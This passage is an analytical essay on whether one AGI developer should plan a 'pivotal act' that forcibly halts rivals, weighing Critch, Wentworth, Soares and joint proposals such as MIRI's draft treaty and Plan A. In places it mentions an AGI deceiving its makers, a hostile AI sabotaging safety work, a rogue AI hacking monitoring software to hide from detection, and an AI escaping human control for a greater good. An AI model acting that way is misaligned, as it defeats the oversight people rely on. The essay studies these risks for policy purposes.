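One of those hints concerns a project's purpose. The American government had hurried because it feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By August 1944, Groves and General George Marshall thought that Germany might well surrender by the following summer, in which case any bombs that were ready would probably be used against Japan. The project had changed its design within weeks, but it kept going when Germany was close to defeat. A team that decides in advance when to change its pivotal act should also decide when it would no longer need one.

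## Should a single organisation plan a pivotal act?

A project that picks a target act is making plans that affect people who have not agreed to them. Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that such plans can do harm as soon as an organisation adopts them, even if it never gets the chance to carry them out. He was writing about plans for an AGI developer to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. The force could be sabotage or threats, and need not injure anybody.

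### What the intention does

A developer planning a pivotal act must hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to cooperate badly with other institutions, which will then stop supporting the developer. He also expects them to get on badly with each other. As the team grows and its members change, newcomers with ordinary outside opinions start to look like people who might betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he warns chief executives that employees willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good may one day decide to use an AGI against their own employer.

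People who change jobs also take their knowledge of the plan with them. Once rivals hear of it, they have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their computers might go wrong. They may also fear that the developer will destroy the world by accident. States have similar reasons for alarm, because the developer plans to act without regard for their borders. Critch thinks frightened rivals will race harder, take more risks and try to carry out their own pivotal act first.

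Another danger is that, once the developer has a powerful AI, it may act before it knows that the AI is safe. After years of preparation, the team will feel pressure to act before competitors can stop it or defend themselves.

These are objections to having the plan, and they would hold even if the act itself were justified. Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones preparing to do it. His main objection to the act itself is that an AGI would carry it out or at least design it, and the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

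Critch gives no example of an organisation that suffered these effects, and he was relieved that the leading AI companies did not seem to have such plans. His argument is therefore a prediction about how people would behave. It is strongest for acts that attack rivals. A project that only planned to upload fifty researchers would not need staff willing to break into anything, though the prospect of people who think 10,000 times faster than officials might still alarm governments.

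### The comparison with joint action

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that listing problems with acting alone does not settle the question, because joint action has problems too. He thought critics had to show either that a unilateral act is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one does not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for joint action does. He thought most critics believed the second claim, but that Critch had not argued for it. Wentworth guessed that a project aiming to act alone is multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one aiming for joint action, even after allowing for how everyone else would react.

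Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses dangerous new abilities to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations, yet the world had not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to regulate, because everybody knows what a plague looks like, while the worst problems with AI are difficult to notice. AI also makes far more money than gain-of-function research. One commenter objected that states might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them. Another answered that a pandemic can threaten states too, as COVID-19 had shown.

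One example can't support a claim about orders of magnitude, and some examples from arms control are more hopeful. In a discussion of Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Bensinger warned that the world might have only one to five years between the first AI that matches top scientists and the point when people can no longer keep up. A commenter replied that countries can negotiate arms control agreements in less than five years. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. The biological weapons treaty is a mixed precedent, since it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

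About a year after his first reply, Wentworth partly conceded. He wrote that he should probably lose "at least some Bayes points", meaning that events had gone somewhat against his prediction. There was still no ban on AI research and he did not expect one, but the world had moved slightly closer to one. He did not withdraw the comparison. The AI companies' calls for limits in 2026 are further evidence against his prediction, though they are not a ban.

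Even if Wentworth is right about which route is more likely to work, Critch's argument affects the calculation. A project pays the price of its intention whether or not it ever gets into a position to act. Let *r* be the chance that it does, *p* the chance that its act then works, and *s* the chance that things go well without an act. Let *d* be the amount by which the plan lowers *s*, by frightening rivals and speeding up the race. If a failed act is a catastrophe, having the plan is worthwhile only if

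r(p − s) > (1 − r)d

Suppose *r* is 5% and *p* is 60%. If *s* is 10%, the plan is worthwhile as long as *d* is less than about 2.6 percentage points. If *s* is 50%, *d* must be less than about half a point. Nobody has measured *d*, but it could plausibly reach half a point if the plan made every rival hurry, so someone with Karnofsky's view of the odds should be very reluctant to see any company adopt such a plan.

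### Founding a project, or finding oneself able

The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea, but he thought people who happen to be able to carry one out perhaps should. By then they would know that AGI had arrived, that other projects were probably close behind, and that regulation had not been enough to stop them. He proposed a norm that good people in this position should take the opportunity.

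Alexander doubted that the norm would speed up the race. He argued that people who want to seize power can do so regardless of the norm, and that good people should be about equally happy for any other good person to succeed. He worried more about a team acting without being sure its AI is safe, but he saw this as a matter for ordinary cost-benefit analysis and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get that analysis systematically wrong.

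The unilateralist's curse applies even to teams that are not biased. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Suppose five teams could each carry out a pivotal act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe. The chance that at least one acts on such a mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bensinger recommended that readers of the 2021 conversations learn about the curse.

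The distinction also assumes that a team can become able to perform a pivotal act without having planned to. That may be true of a simple act. But a target determines what an AI may know, how its developers test it and whom they hire, so a team that unexpectedly took the lead would have an AI with the wrong safeguards for the act. If the team prepared in advance, its staff and rivals could discover the preparations, and Critch's objections would apply again. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander later backed a different approach, which depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly.

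### Would the plan make a race worse?

One commenter on Critch's argument did not think that intending to perform a pivotal act matters much to racing, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. The commenter also suspected that an aligned AGI with any large, long-term task would try to stop the world from ending, since that would ruin the task. If so, rivals should expect such an AGI to attempt something like a pivotal act, whatever its developers have promised.

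The first point is convincing when applied to developers who want to race anyway. It is weaker for companies that would slow down if the others did, as several said in 2026 they would, because fear of a rival's decisive act could be keeping them in the race.

An EA Forum post, *Claim*, models this situation as a game between two equally capable sides. Each side can accelerate its AI development or hold back. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both and the present situation is worth 0. Each side gets *u*₁ if it builds the first friendly AI and *u*₂ if the other side does. Accelerating leads to catastrophe with probability *p*.

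In the first version of the game, whoever builds a friendly AI immediately takes control of all other AI development. If both sides accelerate, the world therefore runs the risk only once. In the second version there is no pivotal act, so if both accelerate, both projects run the risk. The post's author let software do the algebra and did not check the results carefully, so they need recomputing. With *p* = 0.6, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0.5, one side's average payoffs are:

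| | With a pivotal act | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Both accelerate | −0.30 | −0.72 |
| Only this side accelerates | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Only the other side accelerates | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Neither accelerates | 0 | 0 |

With a pivotal act, each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to accelerate, accelerating yields −0.30 and holding back yields −0.40. Both prefer the world in which neither accelerates, but they can still both accelerate because each expects the other to. Without a pivotal act, holding back is better whatever the other side does.

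The post correctly says that a race is always a stable outcome in the first version, however little the sides care about who wins. But it wrongly says that mutual restraint never survives a small chance that the other side slips up. With these numbers, a side should hold back as long as it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to hold back too, which leaves plenty of room for occasional slips. The post used a stricter condition than necessary, requiring holding back to be at least as good as accelerating, whatever the other side does.

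The post also overlooks a middle range in the second version. Keeping *u*₁ and *u*₂ the same and varying *p* gives these stable outcomes:

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | With a pivotal act | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Both accelerate | Both accelerate |
| 14% to 50% | Both accelerate | One accelerates and the other holds back |
| Above 50% | Both or neither | Neither |

If *p* is 10%, both sides race with or without a pivotal act, and the pivotal act reduces the total risk from 19% to 10%. If *p* is 30%, the prospect of a pivotal act draws the second side into the race, but the total risk is 30% either way, provided that without a pivotal act the two sides can settle which of them goes ahead. If *p* is above 50%, neither side would accelerate without a pivotal act, so the prospect of one can create the danger. People who think AGI is nearly certain to be disastrous put *p*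 in this range, and they are also the most likely to want a pivotal act.

They could answer that the game's last row is unrealistic because it assumes that if two developers hold back, nobody else will ever build AGI. If a third developer would go ahead regardless, restraint by the first two no longer avoids the danger. The game also keeps *p* the same whether or not the developers are hurrying, so it leaves out Critch's warning that frightened developers will be less careful. These omissions favour opposite conclusions, and the model gives no way to compare their sizes.

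### Would the authors have to govern the world?

If a company destroyed every rival's hardware, its own government might seize the AI the same day, and other governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild what they lost. Critics argue that to make the halt last, the company would need to defeat the world's armed forces and then either rule or control whoever rules. One commenter described the result as an AI-powered world government.

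When asked a similar question, Yudkowsky replied that nobody would really melt GPUs, which doesn't answer the question for the act he has in mind. Another participant imagined a company making an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore. A sceptic thought larger governments would be very tempted to take the AI from such a weak partner, especially after it had helped destroy other people's property. A third person pointed out that Singapore would be much less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt any object it chose, but that defence works only if the company is already a military power.

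*Winning arms races*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, asks what the winner of an AI race would do next, and compares the winner's position with that of the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once. This could in theory have preserved the monopoly, but the country was never going to do it. Someone who plans to win a race and then ask the AI what to do may likewise have to choose among plans they are unwilling to carry out.

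The objection holds for acts that work by stopping people. Preventing anyone from building AGI means watching for attempts and ending them for as long as the danger lasts, and whoever does this has one of the main powers of a government. The objection applies less to an act that removes the danger in another way. If uploaded researchers solved alignment and everyone adopted the solution, nobody would have to be policed. But Yudkowsky expected the operators of the first task AGI to keep a veto over every powerful use of AGI, so by his account they would hold this power for some time. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that forgoing a pivotal act is also dangerous, because AGI will then spread to many owners and whoever attacks first will probably win.

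### Soares's answer

People often ask Soares whether a small group should have so much control over the future, and in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* he says it should not. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks whoever is able to prevent the catastrophe should do so. In his view, that group should end the danger and then leave the lasting decisions to a process that allows for moral progress. It should not permanently fix anyone's present values, including its own. To show why, Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to do this with their morals two thousand years ago.

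He is fairly confident that the handover would go well if people survive long enough to attempt it. Once nobody can destroy the world with AGI, people can take as long as they need to choose a good process. He also thinks that anyone able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people tend to see why they should not keep the power. As far as he knew, every serious alignment researcher was trying not to impose their own preferences on the future.

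This is a good description of what a decent group should do, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect that a particular group will do it. The researchers Soares described had no such power when they said they would give it up. They might also not be in charge, since a company's executives and its government would have a say. And being able to make an AI follow instructions is weak evidence about what someone will instruct it to do.

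Even a sincere group would have some influence on the outcome, because it would have to decide who takes part in the process, whether uploaded people count, and what nobody may do in the meantime. One reader who strongly agreed with Soares was still troubled that keeping the future free also keeps torture possible. Leaving that question open is a moral choice that some people would reject.

A promise would be easier to believe if it were hard to break. The builders could give the AI a rule they cannot remove, such as a compulsory delay before any permanent decision, or let outsiders hold some of the keys. An alignment researcher on LessWrong has drafted further commitments for a project that has to act alone. The project would obey international law unless breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, and it would never make anybody predictably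 regret having supported it or having failed to oppose it. A reader pointed out that these commitments still allowed the project to punish people who had not helped, and the researcher agreed to rule out threats.

Outsiders would have to check that the AI had these limits, which conflicts with the secrecy Yudkowsky wanted. An inspector has to learn a great deal about the AI and the act to confirm what the AI will do afterwards. The project could admit a few inspectors whom several governments trust, but then it would no longer be acting entirely alone.

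Promises to share the future generously would be valuable, but only if rivals believed them. In the game with a pivotal act, suppose that believed promises from both sides raise *u*₂ from 0.5 to 0.9. Holding back then becomes the better choice once a side thinks there is a 9% chance that the other will hold back, rather than a 33% chance.

Companies' written principles have not been very durable so far. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that AGI should benefit everyone. In April 2026 Sam Altman published new principles, which replaced the charter, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the new principles oppose the concentration of power in a few companies. They are at least as generous as the charter on this point, but OpenAI could rewrite them again.

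### What companies tell their models

A promise might be more convincing if the AI itself would refuse to help break it. Anthropic has published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution counts a global takeover, by AI or by people, among the most catastrophic outcomes. It specifically mentions that Anthropic or its employees might use AI to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power". The version reported in Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (January 2026) also forbids Claude to kill or disempower humanity.

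According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, Claude's constitution requires it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that followed this rule should refuse to help the company forcibly shut down its rivals on its own authority. The wording does not rule out an act that governments had approved, or one that gave nobody power over anyone else. To use Claude for a pivotal act, Anthropic would therefore have to find partners first, choose an act that does not seize power, or change the model.

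Changing the model may not be very difficult. According to the same article, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic told *TIME* that it would not necessarily train models for the American military on the same document. A task AGI built for one pivotal act would also be a specialised model, and it might be unable to apply the rule. Under the minimality principle, its developers would try to keep it from learning about people and politics. That would reduce the danger from the AI's own ambitions, but an AI that knows only physics and manufacturing cannot tell whether its new machine will help somebody take over the world, so its operators could more easily use it for their own ambitions.

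Anthropic can also amend the constitution, and *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* observes that the document does not settle who is in charge of amendments. The post accepts that it is far too early to make amendments difficult, since the constitution is at best a second draft. Claude's highest priority is to avoid undermining legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or train a new model. Claude might therefore refuse to help with a takeover but still let the company train a replacement that would agree. Lawfare argues more broadly that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model.

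The rule still gives some protection. It could stop a few employees from misusing the ordinary model, and a company that wanted an exception would have to involve the people who train and test a new version, any of whom might object or warn outsiders. But a rival cannot tell from the rule what an unpublished model would do.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, by contrast, says the company does not want its models to decide which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions for everyone. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also says that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms, such as acts of violence. A forcible shutdown of rivals could well fall under that rule, but a bloodless one might be harder to classify.

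A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reported that a number of people prefer OpenAI's approach. They fear that an AI with its own long-term goals may decide to escape human control for the greater good, whereas an AI that only follows its current instructions has no reason to. But a developer planning to take power would also want an AI that follows instructions. An AI that can refuse its developer protects everyone else from that developer, as long as it refuses for the right reasons.

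One critic on LessWrong thinks Anthropic's stance against takeovers is unwise in a world where one developer may win everything and nobody can easily prevent it. A company that ruled out acting might leave the decision to someone worse. This is Soares's argument for acting, applied to Anthropic's rule. If Anthropic came to agree, saying so would make its rivals fear it, as Critch described, and keeping quiet would mean its published constitution misled the people it was supposed to reassure.

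## Can the same result be reached without one decisive actor?

Critch objects to one organisation changing the world by itself, but he agrees that the world needs to change. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes three ideas. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to put humanity on a safe path. A pivotal act is a person, institution or AI producing that outcome alone. A pivotal process is many institutions producing it together.

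His example is a worldwide "AI immune system", in which the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of emitters physically disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part in their own territory, even if the finished system were identical.

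Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because no single developer would frighten everyone else with its plans. He does not predict that it will succeed, since the participants would have to solve many coordination problems. He also asks readers to accept, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

### Gentler, or only vaguer?

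Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He suspected the answer was a world dictatorship. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how scary these plans are, and that a plan can sound less scary just because its author has left it vague.

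Other readers pointed out that people could not watch that many computers themselves, so software would have to do it, and software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complex enough for the AI to hack. The AI would only need to suppress the alarm until it was out of reach. False alarms are another problem. If the system checks a million computing facilities once a day and one check in a million gives a false alarm, it will disable an innocent facility about once a day, and some of those facilities will be in countries that never agreed to the system.

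Yudkowsky is right about this example. Critch is arguing about how people reach the outcome, while most of Yudkowsky's questions are about the powers somebody will hold afterward. A shared process can be gentler, because each government can try out its own part and stop if it goes badly. But a network that can disable any computer on Earth is just as dangerous to live under if forty governments built it. Sharing can at most divide control of the network, and Critch's sketch doesn't describe how to do that.

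Comparing a process fairly with a pivotal act requires spelling out the process's powers. Three proposals now do this to different degrees: MIRI's draft treaty, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and a strategy from Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

| | International halt (MIRI) | AI for AI safety (Carlsmith) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US and China, then other states | AI developers and governments | The US and China, then other states |
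| What they enforce | Limits on training and research | A slower pace while AI is useful but cannot yet take over | Tracked chips, public research and a slower pace |
| How long it must hold | As long as alignment takes, possibly decades | Probably some years | Until about 2040 |
| What ends the danger | A proven science of alignment | Safety work, much of it by AI, that keeps ahead of AI's abilities | Alignment research on increasingly capable AI |

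### The proposed halt

MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft's fifteen articles. Countries that sign would be barred from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would handle monitoring.

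The main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so new models would have to use less than a tenth of the computation those did. People could keep using existing models.

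To enforce this, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research, which MIRI's researchers say is normally a bad idea. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. If that continued, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, few enough for governments to interview.

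If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the project stopped.

The draft treaty plainly answers most of the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch. It also confirms his suspicion that a joint approach depends on surveillance and, in the end, on force. But it is considerably less drastic than melting every GPU, because hospitals and businesses could keep using AI, and only people trying to build something the treaty forbids would face the threat of attack.

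The halt could last for decades. MIRI's researchers suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that the methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to take over development. Critics complain that this is not an exit plan. A commenter on *New report*, the LessWrong announcement of the draft, replied that the treaty does create a body able to change the rules. But that body must decide unanimously, so either founding member could keep the halt in place after the other wanted to end it. Either could also block a permanent tightening, because the technical body's director can make emergency changes to key thresholds for only thirty days without the council's approval.

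### AI labour combined with restraint

Carlsmith would not rely on a halt alone, because he doubts that one could last for decades. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already control to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve it further. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or help people hold it back.

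Much of the work in the safety loop would be alignment research. AI could also repair insecure software, forecast risks, and help negotiators design promises that each side can check. Carlsmith calls the result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", because many people and AI systems would contribute and no single action would need to be decisive. This is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, with AI doing much of the labour.

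On this view, the best time to slow down is the "sweet spot" when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. AI would be less help in an earlier slowdown, and a later one would be more dangerous. The sweet spot resembles the range of capability that a pivotal weak act would require, but Carlsmith's conditions are less demanding. Precautions can keep the AI harmless even if it is not weak enough to be harmless without them, and the AI does not have to stop every rival by itself.

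Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot may not exist, or that developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. He also worries that people will be unable to recognise good safety work and that a hostile AI could sabotage it. He does not think developers should race to the sweet spot and then slow down. He argues that outsiders would be right to doubt a promise to slow down later, and that countries that practise restraint early may find it easier later.

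A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's simplest diagrams show only one developer. Each developer has its own most advanced AI and its own limit on what it can handle safely, so this route also needs joint restraint.

Carlsmith takes up that problem in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Like Karnofsky, he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, but for a more hopeful reason. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country rushes ahead alone, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. A government would do it only if it valued a future shared with the rival at less than 56% of one it led itself (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

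However, the result depends on what governments believe. If a government thinks that rushing carries a 5% risk and restraint carries a 1% risk, it will rush unless it values a shared future at least 96% as much as its own. Carlsmith acknowledges that one such government may race whatever the others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down.

He also considers the harm of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for the first few years but may not be for decades. MIRI would answer that a halt should be *able* to last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment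 is.

Countries that want to resume development together would still need a way to show that new models are safe without revealing secrets to rivals. Inside one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator, which can keep the company's secrets. An international regulator would employ people from rival states, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed them would reach China, and perhaps a secret Chinese project too.

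### Plan A

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, deals with the secrecy problem by publishing the research. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two countries begin by declaring their computing facilities and pausing all new training. After long negotiations, companies resume training under joint rules. They must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they may not release the weights, because a secret project could use those to start an intelligence explosion. In the scenario's default course, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in two months.

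The governments also make progress reversible. China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces can easily reach them. If the deal collapses, each country is expected to destroy its own computers before the rival can take them. This arrangement, called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", gives both sides a reason to keep to the deal, but it depends on Canada and Mongolia agreeing to host obvious military targets in exchange for money and jobs.

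The authors considered a complete halt, which they call Plan S, and one of them says it might be better. They prefer Plan A mainly because they think treaties do not last. They note that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after about thirty years, and think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. If a halt did collapse, they would rather the world had spent the time doing alignment research on capable models. Someone who expects a deal to be stable, or thinks more capable models add more danger than help, should prefer the halt.

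Publishing everything also has disadvantages. One commenter on *AI 2040* feared that researchers would discover and share a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries. The commenter wanted inspectors from each country in the other's laboratories and criminal penalties for spreading what they learned. Another reader observed that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups but would not protect the two governments from each other.

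Politics may be the larger difficulty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the US is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how the two governments would monitor each other's computers but gives no procedure for deciding how to respond. MIRI's council has such a procedure, but either founder can block it.

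### What companies and governments have done

Companies and governments moved towards joint restraint in late 2026, though so far mostly in words. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman requested limits that could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, Faisal reported.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI tests this on its own private code and reports the result as a "loss", where lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Under his proposal, labs would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour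 had reached a concrete milestone.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each lab tests on different code, so the scores are not comparable. A limit on pretraining might also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. This limit could miss large differences in ability. In Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's essays also name no outsider to check the scores, whereas Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the labs.

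*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles behind Amodei's proposed legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is delaying its next model and moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

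But Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate Plan A or a halt with China. Lifland would have the United States resume only if China refused, and then go as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down. That fallback, called Plan B, is much closer to one side imposing its will.

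In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree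 on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

None of these proposals or statements is legally binding. Anthropic's delay and a pause that OpenAI says it made in September were costly, but each company could have ended its own at will. If Congress turned Amodei's principles into law, they would bind companies in the United States but no one in China.

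The United States and China have still begun one of the early steps on the path MIRI describes. MIRI expects a treaty to begin with domestic tracking of chips and a promise not to use AI for certain attacks, then continue with secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Verified limits come only after that. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents.

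### Would a joint route be enough, and in time?

Bensinger counted a delay as pivotal only if somebody paired it with a way to reach a good outcome. Plan A pairs its delay with alignment research on increasingly capable models, and MIRI's halt is open-ended, so it could continue until someone finds a solution. Neither guarantees a solution. The companies' proposals do not yet meet Bensinger's standard, because they would slow some developers without covering the rest of the world.

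Time is a more immediate problem. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Work that began now would finish between late 2027 and late 2028, which may be too late if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The project's forecast has moved earlier since July, when it published a plan assuming superintelligence would otherwise come in 2030. The two countries would therefore have to pause first, using whatever rough checks they had, and build better ones during the pause.

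MIRI's draft has a similar difficulty. The institute's researchers wanted AI development to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate it. If such a system already exists, governments must control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and controlling use takes more invasive monitoring. OpenAI's agents already do much of the company's research work, so negotiators may have to include controls on use from the start.

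### One country or one secret project

A joint route, like a pivotal act, has to work against every rival, including participants who cheat and countries that never join. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought that if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

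MIRI argues that a treaty can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is reasonable for small states, which would struggle to replace that supply chain, but it does not help if the United States or China defects. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice to withdraw, but a government that has decided to race may not wait. It could also move quickly because existing chips would survive, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

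Secret projects are harder to rule out. Carlsmith uses an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months. If a secret project has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power and the leader pauses, the project draws level after

8 × log₂(1/*f*) months

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, which would leave 1.5% unaccounted for. If one project held all of them, and had the leader's algorithms at the start, it would reach the paused frontier after these times:

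| Time for algorithms to halve the computing power needed | Project with 10% of the leader's computing power | Project with 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, if AI doubles the pace | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 8 months, the recent pace | 2.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 24 months, if restrictions cut the pace to a third | 6.6 years | 12.1 years |

So tracking chips is probably enough for a pause of a few years, but a halt lasting decades also needs strict limits on research. Carlsmith reaches much the same conclusion. The 12 years in the last cell would also cover most of the time to 2040. However, a small secret project might not match the recent pace even without restrictions, because researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments.

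Plan A offers some extra protection against secret projects because the approved projects keep advancing. A secret project that reached the old frontier in 2034 would face rivals with far better AI, whereas under a complete halt it would be in the lead. But Plan A also involves publishing the algorithms such a project needs. Plan A predicts that a covert Chinese project would be overwhelmingly likely to fail if the checks work as planned.

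### What virus research suggests

Wentworth doubted joint action partly because the world had not banned gain-of-function research. Carlsmith lists this research among the kinds that governments already make illegal. Both can be right if some countries restrict the research at home but the world as a whole does not. Carlsmith worries most about this difference between domestic and international control.

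The comparison works badly for large training runs. A virus laboratory is small and uses fairly ordinary equipment, whereas frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them using machines built by ASML. Governments can therefore track the chips much more easily than they could track laboratory equipment.

Research on algorithms is much more like virus research. A small team can do some of it with little visible equipment, and Carlsmith worries that monitoring good enough to catch every such team would itself be frightening. Wentworth's example is therefore a better argument against a ban lasting decades than against a pause of a few years.
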